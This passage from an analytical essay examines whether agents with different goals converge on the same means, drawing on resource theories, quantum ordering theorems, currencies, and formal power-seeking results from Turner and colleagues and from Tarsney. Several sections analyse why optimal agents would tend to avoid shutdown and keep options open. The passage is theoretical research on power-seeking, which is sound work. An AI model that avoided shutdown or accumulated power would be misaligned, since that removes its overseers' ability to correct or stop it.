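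The holiday-maker's utility for Bangkok came from the same kind of procedure, with Amsterdam and Cardiff as the reference points. The difference is that thermodynamics combines different amounts of the two reference states, while decision theory gives each one a probability.

One could also find 0.54 from the other side, as the smallest share of hot water in a combination that the water at 50 °C can become. The two answers agree only if the water is comparable with every combination. Lieb and Yngvason therefore assume at first that any two states of a system are comparable. They call this the comparison hypothesis, write that it is "not at all obvious physically", and later derive it for simple systems from further axioms.

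Without the hypothesis, a state's entropy can have a range of possible values. Suppose that combinations with up to 0.5 of hot water can become X, that X can become combinations with 0.6 or more, and that X is incomparable with the combinations in between. Any entropy for X from 0.5 to 0.6 then fits these comparisons. *Bluff your way in the second law of thermodynamics*, a critical study of the law's many versions, calls the derivation of entropy true progress. It also quotes Lieb and Yngvason's reminder that entropy determines which processes are possible "between comparable states, of course".

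*The Mathematical Structure of the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, also by Lieb and Yngvason, explains that their theorems don't depend on the physical meaning of accessibility. The same construction could therefore define the usefulness of an agent's situation, on a scale from destitution to great wealth, if such situations met its requirements. One requirement is that systems can be divided and put side by side. A kilogram of water can be halved, and perhaps a prison sentence can too, but being alive can't. The construction also requires comparability, which physicists can derive for simple systems but which is in doubt for agents.

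### No total order for larger quantum systems

A theory might have incomparable states only because someone chose its free operations badly. In October 2026, Ao, de Vicente and Streltsov (2026), in *Total Ordering of Resources*, ruled out this explanation for most quantum systems. They proved that no nontrivial quantum resource theory is totally ordered if the system has dimension three or more. (The dimension is the number of states that a single measurement can tell apart with certainty. A qubit, the quantum version of a bit, has dimension two.)

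The theorem makes few assumptions. It assumes that some states are free and some aren't, that any random mixture of free states is free, and that any state that free states can approximate as closely as one likes is also free. Ao and colleagues count as free every physical operation that never turns a free state into one that isn't free. This is the largest possible set of free operations for these free states, so any pair of states that is incomparable under it is also incomparable under every smaller set.

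The proof for dimension three assumes that the order is total and derives a contradiction:

Datta and colleagues showed that in a totally ordered theory any pure state can become any other. Every pure state is therefore the same distance, r, from its nearest free state.

If the order is total, an even mixture of two perfectly distinguishable pure states must be at a distance of either 0 or r from the nearest free state.

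In dimension three, some pairs of pure states give a distance of 0 and others give r. But we can smoothly rotate a pair of one kind into a pair of the other, and the distance changes smoothly too. The distance would therefore have to pass through values between 0 and r, which is impossible.

For higher dimensions, the proof finds a three-dimensional part of the system to which the same argument applies.

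Qubits are an exception. In one totally ordered qubit theory, the only free state is the completely random one, and the free operations are those that leave it unchanged. Less random states rank higher. Datta and colleagues described every totally ordered theory of a single qubit, and in each, the free states are those within some fixed distance of the completely random state.

Classical systems of any size can also have a total order. Ao and colleagues give an example, restated here with a ball and three cups. Suppose a distribution is free if the ball is under the first cup with a probability of at least 0.6, and the free operations are those that keep every free distribution free. One of them leaves the ball alone if it is under the first cup, and otherwise hides it again at random, with probabilities the agent has chosen in advance. This can turn (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) into any distribution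 whose first probability is at least 0.2. The value of a distribution whose first probability is p is then 0.6 − p, or zero if p is more than 0.6. One distribution can be converted into another exactly when its value is at least as high. The same three cups had incomparable distributions when the free operations were random shuffles.

The theorem therefore doesn't show that an agent's everyday situations include incomparable ones. For classical systems, whether they do depends on which operations are free. The theorem also doesn't cover catalysts, conversions of many copies at once, or restricted families of states. As Ao and colleagues point out, pure-state entanglement becomes totally ordered, ranked by entropy, when laboratories convert very large numbers of copies. Such conversions allow small errors that vanish as the number of copies grows. Of the two lists that no catalyst could make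 comparable, the more even one ranks higher because it has higher entropy.

### Money

Even if many things are incomparable, an agent may still be able to measure them against a common standard. Krämer and del Rio (2016), in *Currencies in resource theories*, define a currency as a set of resources with two properties. First, any two resources in the set are comparable, so each can have a number for its rank. Second, an agent can convert some amount of the currency into anything the currency is meant to measure, and can convert any such thing into some amount of the currency, possibly zero. Besides money, their examples include maximally entangled pairs of qubits, mechanical work, and the equilibrium states in Lieb and Yngvason's theory. Del Rio and colleagues note that not every resource theory has a currency.

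The cost of a thing in a currency is never less than its yield. Otherwise an agent could buy it, sell it for more than it paid, and end up with more currency than it started with. The gap between the two represents the losses from trading. Suppose second-hand goods have these prices:

| Item | Yield (selling price) | Cost (buying price) |
|---|---|---|
| Piano | £2,000 | £3,000 |
| Motorbike | £7,500 | £9,000 |
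| Car | £8,000 | £10,000 |
| Boat | £6,000 | £12,000 |

A car owner can get a piano, because selling the car brings in more than the piano costs. A boat owner can't get a car, because the car has a higher yield and no conversion raises the yield. A car owner can't get a boat either, because the boat has a higher cost and no conversion raises the cost. The car and the boat are therefore incomparable. The motorbike can't be exchanged for the car, but the prices don't settle whether the car can be exchanged for the motorbike, which depends on whether somebody will swap them directly.

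Krämer and del Rio call a currency tight for a resource if the resource's cost and yield in that currency are equal and some amount of the currency can be exchanged for the resource in either direction. The resources for which a currency is tight form a total order. Money therefore ranks everything in a market where every good is for sale and trading involves no losses, as in the fairer market for wood and grain. Real markets have fees, taxes and dealers' margins, and not everything is for sale in them.

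A currency can also be unfair, meaning that the price of a conversion depends on how much currency the agent already has. Krämer and del Rio give the example of a shop that offers a rich customer a discount so that he will come back. Being richer can also make a purchase more expensive, if the buyer has only a large note and the shop has no change.

A resource's cost and yield can depend on the choice of currency. Krämer and del Rio note that one can build a currency in any theory by choosing a set of comparable resources that is as large as possible, though some resources may not be obtainable with it. In the building with three doors, one such set consists of the empty ring, the cellar key, the cellar and office keys, and all three keys, with values from 0 to 3. In this currency, the cellar key costs 1 and yields 1. The attic key costs 3, because only the full ring can be converted into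 it, and yields 0. If we build the currency from the attic key upwards instead, these figures are swapped. The order gives no reason to prefer either currency.

### Finding a yardstick

The usual arguments that a competent agent maximises expected utility already rely on something like money. Omohundro's driver, who goes round in circles between three cities, wastes time and energy, but that counts against the driver's preferences only if the driver would rather have the time and energy. Some writers on AI alignment have made the general point that such arguments treat a resource as a measuring stick of utility. This requires that more of the resource is better, other things being equal, and that amounts of it add up. One can then infer the agent's other preferences from what it will give up the resource to get.

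This creates a circularity for the convergence thesis. If we work out what else agents want by assuming that they want money, we can't present their wanting money as a discovery. The same writers ask how one could recognise a measuring stick without assuming that it is one. Given a simulation of a world with unfamiliar physics, what procedure would pick out its resources?

The definition of a currency suggests a partial answer, although Krämer and del Rio don't apply it to this problem. One could look for a set of things that are all comparable with each other, that can buy everything else, and whose buying and selling prices agree. This test doesn't refer to anyone's goals, but it needs a list of free operations, and there may be nothing that passes it. Neither good passes in the original wood-and-grain market, where a unit of grain traded in large amounts takes 2 units of wood to buy and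 yields only ½ when sold.

Ability is a particularly hard case. Imagine someone who hasn't yet raised any money or met any collaborators, but who understands the world so well that she will almost certainly succeed at whatever she tries. She can turn her understanding into money and still have it afterwards, so it works like a catalyst. Suppose that she can use a skill to turn 2 units of wood into 3 whenever she likes. Any additive value f then satisfies

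f(skill) + 2f(wood) ≥ f(skill) + 3f(wood),

which means that f(wood) is zero or less. Wood can't measure anything for her, because she can have as much of it as she wants. If using the skill takes an hour, and her state records how many hours she has left, the left-hand side gains the value of an hour and the condition becomes

f(hour) ≥ f(wood).

Wood can now have a positive value, but only if an hour of her time is worth at least as much as a unit of wood.

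## Directed orders: a state at least as useful as both

The convergence thesis does not require a total order. A fisherman who wants a boat and a farmer who wants a tractor disagree about which is more useful, but enough money to buy either would suit both. In a directed order, every pair of states has such an upper bound. If state A suits one agent and state B suits another, some state C can be converted into either, so C is at least as useful to the first agent as A and to the second as B. This property seems to be the formal core of the claim that agents with different ends want the same means.

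Directedness is a weaker property than it looks. It is easy to prove, and an order can be directed without giving any two agents a reason to pursue the same thing.

### Holding both at once

Suppose an agent can discard anything at no cost, and can hold any two resources together. The order is then directed, because x + y is an upper bound of x and y:

The agent can discard y, so y ≥ 0.

Adding x to both sides gives x + y ≥ x.

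In the same way, x ≥ 0 gives x + y ≥ y.

Coecke and colleagues derive x + y ≥ x for what they call "waste-free" theories, in which everything is freely disposable. The proof does not assume that anyone wants x or y, so the result holds for old bus tickets as well as for grain.

Without free disposal, two states may have no upper bound. Chemists can always put two molecules side by side, but no reaction destroys atoms. Anything that can turn entirely into one molecule of methane must contain exactly four hydrogen atoms, and anything that can turn entirely into one molecule of water must contain exactly two. Nothing meets both conditions, so methane and water have no upper bound.

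Holding both states can also be more than an agent needs to do at least as well as with either one. In Coecke and colleagues' theory of food, where all people can do with their food is eat it, 3 apples and 1 banana combined with 1 apple and 4 bananas make 4 apples and 5 bananas. But 3 apples and 4 bananas are enough to rank at least as high as each of the two holdings. This is their least upper bound, meaning that every other upper bound can be turned into it, here by eating the surplus.

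### Several upper bounds and no least one

In the wood-and-grain market, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have no least upper bound. Any two units of goods can become one unit of wood or one unit of grain, so the upper bounds are all the holdings with at least two units. The smallest are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). Obtaining them from wood alone takes 2, 3 and 4 units respectively, but obtaining them from grain alone takes 4, 3 and 2, so no two of them are comparable.

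An agent who wants as much wood as possible prefers (2, 0), one who wants as much grain as possible prefers (0, 2), and one who needs one unit of each can use only (1, 1). Because the order is directed, some larger holdings suit all three agents. Both (2, 1) and (1, 2) do, but they are also incomparable, so the agents still disagree about which of the two is better.

The market has no voucher that its holder can exchange for one unit of either wood or grain. For goals about wood and grain, such a voucher would be at least as useful as either unit and no more useful than any holding of two units. Coecke and colleagues call a resource that lies between others in this way a "proxy resource". A theory has the Riesz interpolation property if it has a proxy resource whenever each of several resources can become each of several others. The wood-and-grain market lacks this property because (2, 0)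 and (1, 1) can each become either (1, 0) or (0, 1), but no holding lies between the two pairs.

In Tarsney's framework, any two decision trees A and B can be combined into a third tree that begins with a choice between them. The lotteries available at its start are those of A and B and all mixtures of them. Any tree that offers every lottery from both A and B also offers these mixtures, so the new tree is a least upper bound. Its value to an agent with utility function u is the larger of u(A) and u(B).

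Tarsney's order on all possible decision trees is therefore directed. However, a possible tree may not be available to any agent. For example, a couple can imagine a contract that lets them choose between two wedding venues on the morning of the wedding, but they may not find anyone willing to sell it.

### A greatest state or an endless ladder

If a directed order has finitely many states, one of them is at least as high as all the others. To find it, list the states and take an upper bound of the first two. Then take an upper bound of that state and the next one on the list, and continue to the end. In the building with three locked doors, this procedure leads to the ring with all three keys. (Absolute power, which Tarsney discusses, would be a greatest state of this kind.)

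An infinite directed order may have no greatest state. In the wood-and-grain market, no holding can become one with more units, so there is always a better holding. But enough wood can become any given holding. For example, 10 units of wood can become (0, 5), (7, 1) or (3, 3), so if three agents each wanted a different one of these, the wood would be enough for whichever of them held it. For any finite list of agents who each want a particular holding, some amount of wood would be enough in the same way.

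*Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids* describes the same pattern with graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Graph H ranks at least as high as graph G if we can assign each point of G to a point of H so that points joined in G are also joined in H. A complete graph has a line between every pair of points. The complete graph on eight points ranks at least as high as every graph with eight points or fewer, but below the complete graph on nine.

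Omohundro's claim about resources is closer to describing an ascending chain of states than a greatest state. Agents can agree that each state in the chain is at least as good as the one below it and still disagree about how many resources are worth acquiring, since someone who needs ten units of wood gains nothing from an eleventh.

### Upper bounds out of reach

Free operations never lead to a strictly higher state, so an agent with one unit of wood can't use them to reach any holding that would also suit an agent who wants grain. It would need something that free operations don't provide, such as a gift.

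*Local Transformations of Multiple Multipartite States* (2020) notes that two laboratories can't turn a weakly entangled state into a maximally entangled one with certainty, but they always have a nonzero chance of succeeding. The convertibility order leaves out conversions that only sometimes succeed.

Earning money doesn't break the rule if the state includes the agent's free time. A worker with ten free hours and no money can become a worker with two free hours and £100, so the first state ranks at least as high as the second, even though the worker has less money in it.

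For the same reason, the set of states that an agent can reach from its current state is always directed, and its greatest state is the current one. Directedness within this set therefore gives the agent no reason to move to another state.

Thorstad discusses an example from the power-seeking literature in which an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. It can never leave a room it has entered. Only the starting state keeps both rooms available, so it is their only upper bound. The set of states after the first move is therefore not directed, but adding the starting state makes it directed.

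In this example, even shutdown is incomparable with being in a room. An agent in either room has no way to shut down, so if shutting down were its only goal, it would do worse there than in the shutdown state.

### States that exclude each other

The proof that holding both states is an upper bound assumes that an agent can combine states. Del Rio and colleagues call the usual assumption that systems have separate, combinable parts very strong and unrealistic in natural settings. They start with states of the whole world and then look for parts.

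Suppose that training as a surgeon takes up all of a person's twenties, and so does a career as a dancer. Then no one can be both a surgeon and a dancer at thirty, and a thirty-year-old can't become either at will. A gifted twenty-year-old might rank above both, but neither the surgeon nor the dancer can be twenty again.

A fixed budget has a similar effect, but only on ambitious goals. Suppose a student has ten years to study arithmetic and biology, and each level takes one year. The possible states are pairs of levels (a, b) with a + b ≤ 10. The states (6, 0) and (0, 4) have an upper bound, (6, 4), which takes exactly ten years, so the same education could serve someone who needs level 6 arithmetic and someone who needs level 4 biology. The states (6, 0) and (0, 5) have no upper bound, because reaching both levels would take eleven years.

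Some real entangled states exclude each other. When two laboratories hold one qubit each and telephone calls are free, one maximally entangled state can become every other state, so the order is directed. But de Vicente, Spee and Kraus (2013) explain in *The maximally entangled set of multipartite quantum states* that no such state exists for more than two laboratories. With three qubits, the states that entangle all three laboratories come in two types, GHZ and W, and a state of one type can never become a state of the other. No three-qubit state can be an upper bound of both, because it would have to belong to both types. The laboratories could hold both a GHZ state and a W state, but they would need six qubits.

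De Vicente, Spee and Kraus replace the single best state with the smallest set of states from which the laboratories can make all other fully entangled states. For three qubits, this set is infinite but makes up a vanishingly small share of all states, while for four it contains almost every state. Almost all four-qubit states are isolated, meaning that the laboratories can't convert them into any other fully entangled state or make them from any other state, apart from reversible changes that each laboratory can make on its own. Most pairs therefore have no upper bound among four-qubit states.

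### Confluence: paths that meet again

Computer scientists use the word "convergent" for something else. A rewriting system is a set of rules for replacing one expression with another, such as the rules of arithmetic. It is confluent if, whenever one expression can become A or B, some expression D can be reached from both:

```
      S
    ↙   ↘
  A       B
    ↘   ↙
      D
```

For example, we can simplify (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) to 3 × (3 + 4) or to (1 + 2) × 7, and both lead to 21. A rewriting system is convergent if it is confluent and every sequence of steps ends. The final result then doesn't depend on the order of the steps.

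A directed order needs a state above every pair:

```
      C
    ↙   ↘
  A       B
```

An order is confluent if any two states with a state above them both also have a state below them both. Neither directedness nor confluence implies the other. The drawing with C at the top is directed, but it isn't confluent, because no state is below both A and B. If we turn it upside down, so that A and B can both become C and nothing can become both A and B, the order is confluent but not directed.

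Free disposal makes every order confluent, because any two agents can reach the same state by throwing everything away. Two traders who made opposite choices in the wood-and-grain market, for example, can both reach (0, 0). Mortality has the same effect if death counts as a single state that every living agent can reach. People who call survival a convergent goal do not mean convergence on states like these.

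### Bottlenecks: a state on the way to many goals

A bottleneck is a state that every route to many different goals passes through:

```
              G1
            ↗
S  →  M  →    G2
            ↘
              G3
```

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error which actions earn rewards, look for bottleneck states because these make good subgoals. The survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) gives the example of two rooms joined by a doorway. An agent that has learned to reach the doorway can use that skill for any goal in the second room. The survey calls bottlenecks "largely task-agnostic" because they depend on how states are connected, not on which states earn a reward.

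We can find them by counting how often a state lies on the shortest paths between other states. In the drawing, M lies on the only path from S to each of the three goals, so it scores 3. If we add a state E that gives a second, equally short route from S to G3, M scores 1 + 1 + ½ = 2½ and E scores ½. The score therefore also identifies states that are useful for reaching most goals but not all.

M is an upper bound of the three goals, since it can become any of them. The agent can also reach M from S and must pass through M to reach any of the goals, which isn't true of every upper bound. S and M have the same value for each goal, so the agent loses nothing by moving to M.

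If a farmer in a village can swap grain directly for a tractor, and a fisherman can swap fish directly for a boat, neither man needs money to get what he wants. Enough money to buy either is still an upper bound of the tractor and the boat. If the sellers instead accept only cash, money becomes a bottleneck, and we can predict that both men will try to get some.

Informal arguments about convergent goals usually rely on something close to a bottleneck. In an Arbital example, explorers find huge pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet. They infer that intelligent beings built them, without knowing what for, because efficient ways of moving matter and energy would help with many projects. Making diamonds and making paperclips may have similar early steps even if they have almost nothing in common at the end. Arbital concludes that we may be able to predict some "intervening states"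 without knowing an agent's final goal.

These predictions require only that the best routes to most goals pass through the same state, not that every possible route does. Someone could make paperclips without superconductors, and an agent whose goal included avoiding superconductors would do so. A score based on shortest paths therefore fits the predictions better than a strict definition does.

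A bottleneck can also be a set of several states. The survey describes another method that divides the states into two groups, one containing the start and the other the goal, so that as little traffic as possible crosses between them. The bottleneck is the set of states where the crossings arrive. For a traveller who can reach San Francisco only by buying a £400 ticket, having at least £400 might be such a bottleneck, whatever the exact amount she has when she buys it.

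Bottlenecks depend on where an agent starts. An agent already in the second room doesn't need the doorway, and someone who inherited a boat doesn't need money to buy one. A bottleneck also gives an agent a reason to pass through a state, but not to stay there or collect more of what it provides. Arbital points out that although everyone on a plane has a ticket, we can't infer that they would probably buy another if offered one.

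## Usefulness for most goals instead of all

If ranking A above B requires A to serve every goal at least as well as B, one unusual goal can leave the two unranked. The goal of being shut down did this to the shutdown state and the rooms that an agent can't leave. The convergence thesis doesn't require usefulness for every goal, since Bostrom wrote only of a wide range of final goals. A weaker standard ranks A above B if A serves most goals better.

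There are infinitely many goals, so it isn't obvious what "most" means. Some researchers have given each goal a probability and taken an average, and others have sorted the goals into finite groups and counted within each group.

### POWER

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies Markov decision processes, the standard models of reinforcement learning. Such a model has a finite set of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which fixes the probabilities of the possible next states. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number, and the agent collects the reward of every state it visits. A reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as a reward now, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

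Let V_R(s) be the largest total that an agent with reward function R can expect to collect from state s. Then

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of V_R(s) − R(s) over reward functions R.

The average uses a chosen probability distribution over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into a per-step value, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

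The example with two rooms and a shutdown state comes from this paper. The room on the right has two places, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. The room on the left also has two places, but the agent can stay only in the first. If it visits the second, it has to go straight back. Suppose each place has an independent random reward, spread evenly between 0 and 1. One such number averages 1/2, and the larger of two averages 2/3. This gives:

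| State | What the agent can do | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Nothing | 1/2 |
| Left room, first place | Stay, or alternate between the two places | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) |
| Right room, second place | Settle in whichever place is better | 2/3 |

If γ is 0.9, the figure for the left room is about 0.59. This is lower than the figure for the right room because an agent that prefers the second place on the left can be there only every other step.

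POWER is a single number, so it ranks every pair of states, but the ranking depends on the distribution. If we were certain that the agent wanted only to be shut down, the shutdown state would have the most POWER. The distribution has the same role here as the weights in Kreps's theorem.

### Counting goals by permuting them

Turner and colleagues avoid choosing a distribution by taking any reward function and considering every way to reassign its rewards among the states. They call the resulting set of reward functions an orbit. Suppose an agent can end up in a shutdown state or in either of two places in a room, and only its final position matters. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these three states in six ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, so the other four favour the room.

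The rewards 1, 0 and 0 can be arranged in three ways, of which one favours shutdown and two favour the room. With 1, 1 and 0, one arrangement favours the room and the other two are ties. For any three rewards, at least as many arrangements favour the room as favour shutdown.

Turner and colleagues say that an inequality holds "for most" if it wins or ties this count in every orbit. They also permute whole distributions over reward functions, and a single reward function is a special case. Their theorem about POWER uses two more definitions:

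- F(s) is the set of visit records available from s. A visit record lists the discounted time that the agent expects to spend in each state if it follows a given policy, meaning a fixed rule for choosing actions.
- F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if we can exchange some states in pairs, leaving the rest alone, so that every record in F(s′) becomes a record in F(s).

The theorem is:

If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then for every γ from 0 to 1, POWER(s) ≥ POWER(s′) for most bounded distributions over reward functions.

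(In fact F(s) needs to copy only those records in F(s′) that are the single best option for some reward function and some γ. If F(s) also has a record of this kind with no counterpart in F(s′), the reverse inequality doesn't hold for most distributions when γ is strictly between 0 and 1.)

The proof pairs up arrangements of the rewards. For a single reward function, it goes like this:

Suppose some arrangement makes s′ better than s. Now let each pair of exchanged states trade rewards.

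From s, the agent can follow the copy and collect whatever s′ offered before the trade, so s is now worth at least as much as s′ was.

The agent can now collect from s′ only what it could collect from the copy inside F(s) before the trade, so s′ is now worth at most as much as s was then.

Since s′ used to be better than s, s is now better than s′.

Repeating the trade restores the original rewards, so the trade matches each arrangement that favours s′ with a different one that favours s. The arrangements that favour s′ therefore can't outnumber those that favour s.

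In the example, the right room contains a copy of the left room, and each room contains a copy of shutdown. A related theorem covers agents that care only about their long-run average reward. For most reward functions, such an agent does best to avoid any particular state it could never leave, provided it could settle permanently in another state.

Here "most" means only at least half of each orbit. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the figure to three-quarters for the example with two rooms. The agent can stay for ever in four states: shutdown, one place on the left and two on the right. By symmetry, each is the single best of the four in the same share of arrangements, which is at most a quarter. That share shrinks as more such states are added, and the paper suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best for Pac-Man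 to die immediately.

Agents may not want to stay in a state with high POWER. For example, a hall might have doors to four rooms, each of which locks behind anyone who enters. With the same random rewards, the hall has a POWER of 5/6, because the agent can choose the best of five places, while each room has a POWER of only 1/2. But the agent stays in the hall only if the hall has the highest reward, which happens one time in five. Turner and colleagues also describe an environment in which going to the state with more POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

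### Goals about whole histories

These results depend on what the goals are about. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button at each of three steps. If it presses red first, it loses control, and its later presses don't affect the pictures on its screen. If it presses green first, different later presses produce different pictures.

Suppose goals concern only the pictures. Pressing red first can lead to only one sequence of pictures, while green can lead to four. Red is then the only best first move in at most one-fifth of the arrangements of any goal.

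Now suppose that goals concern the whole history of presses and pictures. Pressing red first also leads to four histories, because the agent can still press the buttons in four ways even though the presses have no effect. Swapping these histories one-for-one with the four that begin with green turns every goal that favours red into one that favours green, and vice versa. Equally many goals therefore favour each first move, so the tendency to keep control disappears. The same argument works for any number of steps.

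This needs a record that keeps registering presses after the agent has lost control, and a security camera wouldn't provide one for an agent that had been blown up, since such an agent presses nothing. It is also hard to see why anyone would build a machine that cared about presses with no effect. These objections are reasons to leave certain goals out, but a claim about most possible goals can't leave them out without an argument. Goals that ignore the presses are a vanishingly small share of all the goals about presses and pictures.

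### Tarsney's random agents

Tarsney's agents care about final outcomes instead of discounted rewards. There are finitely many outcomes, at least three, and an agent may value them in any way. As before, L(A) is the set of lotteries available in state A.

To express ignorance about an agent's goals, he draws its utility function at random. The probability distribution must meet three conditions:

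- Symmetric: exchanging utilities between outcomes doesn't change how probable an assignment of utilities is.
- Regular: every region of possible utility functions that has some volume also has some probability.
- Almost surely non-uniform: the probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero, since such an agent would have no goals.

He calls an expected utility maximiser with such a utility function a random agent. It picks at random between equally good options. Suppose a relation ranks A above B, and a random agent has to choose between them. The relation is weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose A as B, strictly convergent if it is always more likely to choose A, and absolutely convergent if it chooses A with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every distribution of the permitted kind.

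Tarsney then defines four ways in which A can give an agent more power than B:

| Relation | A ranks above B when | His result |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | L(A) contains all of L(B) and more | Strictly convergent |
| Interiority | L(B) lies inside L(A), away from its edge | Absolutely convergent |
| Permuted inclusion | L(A) contains a relabelled copy of L(B) and more | Only weakly convergent |
| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy of L(B) lies inside L(A), away from its edge | Strictly convergent |

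Inclusion has the same form as the convertibility order, with sets of lotteries in place of reachable sets. Inclusion is also the usefulness order for all utility functions, so it adds no rankings to those we already had. Proposition 1 shows how a ranking that holds for every goal bears on what a random agent will choose:

Suppose L(A) contains all of L(B) and a lottery l not in L(B). By the hyperplane separation theorem, some utility function makes l better than every lottery in L(B) by a margin δ.

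If we change each outcome's utility by less than δ/2, l is still better. So A is strictly better for a whole region of utility functions, and by regularity this region has positive probability.

B is not strictly better than A under any utility function, because everything in L(B) is also in L(A). When A is not strictly better either, the agent is indifferent and chooses each option half the time.

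The agent is therefore more likely to choose A, but it isn't certain to, because the best lottery for its goal may be available from both states.

Proposition 2 removes this exception. If L(B) lies away from the edge of L(A), then A is strictly better for every agent that doesn't value all outcomes equally, and agents that value them all equally have probability zero.

### Relabelling the outcomes

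The other two relations can rank states that inclusion leaves unranked. Tarsney's idea is that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, only the width of its range of lotteries should matter, not which outcomes it can bring about.

Suppose the outcomes are winning a bicycle, a telescope or a violin. Option A offers a choice between two lotteries, with probabilities (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) for the three prizes in that order. Option B is the single lottery (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Swapping the probabilities of the bicycle and the telescope turns B's lottery into the first of A's, so A ranks above B in permuted inclusion.

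However, a random agent is no more likely to choose A than B. All three lotteries give the violin the same probability, so an agent that prefers the bicycle to the telescope chooses B, and one that prefers the telescope chooses A. The two preferences are equally likely by symmetry. A's extra lottery doesn't help agents that prefer the bicycle, and those that prefer the telescope would have chosen A without it. Proposition 3 is therefore limited to weak convergence.

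The proof of Proposition 3 assumes that a random agent is equally likely to prefer a set of lotteries or a relabelled copy of it. That is true if the relabelling only exchanges outcomes in pairs. Exchanging the utilities in the same way then turns each goal that favours the original into one that favours the copy, and the reverse. Turner and colleagues require such exchanges in their definition of a copy. Tarsney allows any permutation, and the step fails for some of them. Consider three prize wheels:

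| Wheel | Bicycle | Telescope | Violin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Each wheel is a relabelled copy of the others, with the prizes moved round in a circle. Suppose a random agent wants just one of the prizes and is equally likely to want any of them. It prefers wheel 1 to wheel 2 if it wants the bicycle or the telescope, so it chooses wheel 1 with probability 2/3. Permuted inclusion treats the two wheels as equal, which for a weakly convergent relation would require a probability of 1/2. (These goals alone don't form a regular distribution, but spreading a small probability over all other goals hardly changes the figure.)

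Permuted interiority has the same problem. Suppose agents who choose wheel 2 can also shift its probabilities by up to a few percentage points in any direction. A copy of wheel 1 now lies in the interior of the set of lotteries on offer, but about two-thirds of the agents still choose wheel 1. Propositions 3 and 4 therefore need the restriction to exchanges in pairs.

With that restriction, the proof of Proposition 4 works as follows. Let B′ be the copy of B that lies inside A:

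An agent that prefers B′ to B also prefers A to B, because A offers everything in B′. By symmetry, a random agent is as likely to prefer B′ to B as to prefer B to B′. So a random agent is at least as likely to choose A as B.

If we gradually blend a utility function that ranks B above B′ into one with the opposite ranking, at some point the blend assigns B and B′ equal utility.

At that point A is better than both, since it contains lotteries slightly better than the best in B′.

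If we move the blend back a little, it ranks B above B′ but still ranks A above B. Regularity gives such utility functions positive probability, so A is strictly more likely.

(If B is its own copy, it already lies inside A, and Proposition 2 applies.) The agent may still choose B. For example, if B gives the bicycle with probability 0.8 and A offers only lotteries close to a 0.8 chance of the telescope, an agent that wants the bicycle chooses B.

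### Majorities that go round in circles

The wheels also raise doubt about whether usefulness for most goals is an order at all. Among agents that want a single prize, two-thirds prefer wheel 1 to wheel 2. The two-thirds that want the bicycle or the violin prefer wheel 2 to wheel 3, and the two-thirds that want the telescope or the violin prefer wheel 3 to wheel 1. Each agent's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, as they can in an election with three candidates.

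Turner and colleagues require the count to come out the same way in every orbit. This removes the circle, because the majorities are reversed among agents that want to avoid a single prize and don't mind which of the others they get. But the relation is still not transitive. A fourth wheel with probabilities (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) ties with wheel 1 in every orbit, because it is wheel 1 with the bicycle and telescope exchanged. It also ties with wheel 2, because it is wheel 2 with the telescope and violin exchanged. Wheels 1 and 2 don't tie, because agents that want one prize mostly favour wheel 1 and those that want to avoid one prize mostly favour wheel 2.

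The relation "at least as useful for most goals" is not transitive, so it is not a preorder, unlike the convertibility order and the usefulness order. Turner and colleagues also warn that a chain of comparisons may not hold as a whole for most goals, even when each comparison does. For example, most distributions rank the right room above the left, and most rank the left room above shutdown, but these need not be the same distributions.

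### No complete ranking

Inclusion leaves many pairs of states unranked, and relabelling the outcomes still leaves some unranked. Tarsney shows (Proposition 5) that no relation comparing every two decision trees is even weakly convergent, so a measure of power that ranks every pair of states cannot also predict which state a random agent is more likely to choose.

With three prizes, his proof compares two games. In the first, the agent strikes out one prize and then has a probability of 1/2 of getting each of the others. In the second, the agent names one prize, which it gets with probability 3/5, and the other two have a probability of 1/5 each. The best expected utilities are:

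| Utilities of the three prizes | Strike out a prize | Name a prize |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 4/5 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1/2 | 3/5 |

If the distribution contains only the arrangements of (0, 1, 1), the agent always chooses to strike out a prize. If it contains only the arrangements of (1, 0, 0), the agent always chooses to name one. Both distributions are symmetric, and regular distributions can come as close to them as we like. So a relation that ranks either game at least as high as the other is wrong about one of these two kinds of agent.

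Tarsney describes the two kinds of agent as easy and hard to please. An agent that likes most outcomes mainly wants the power to prevent the few bad ones, while an agent that likes hardly any wants the power to bring about its favourites. In these games, the choice depends on how the agent values its middle prize. If b, m and w are the utilities of the best, middle and worst prizes, striking out the worst is better when

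(b + m)/2 > (3b + m + w)/5,

which simplifies to m − w > (b − w)/3. The agent strikes out a prize if its middle prize is more than a third of the way up from the worst to the best. Symmetry tells us nothing about how far up the middle prize is likely to be. If the three utilities are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the middle one is equally likely to be anywhere between the other two, so two-thirds of agents strike out a prize. Another distribution would give another figure.

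Tarsney considers one natural measure of power: the highest probability that the agent can give to each set of outcomes, averaged over all the sets. Three prizes form eight sets, including the empty one. The measure is 0.6875 for the first game, where the agent strikes out a prize, and 0.65 for the second, so it ranks the first game higher. But an agent that wants only one of the prizes would always choose the second game.

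He concludes that any notion of power that ignores how a class of agents gets its goals will either leave some pairs of states unranked or fail to predict what those agents choose.

### Absolute power

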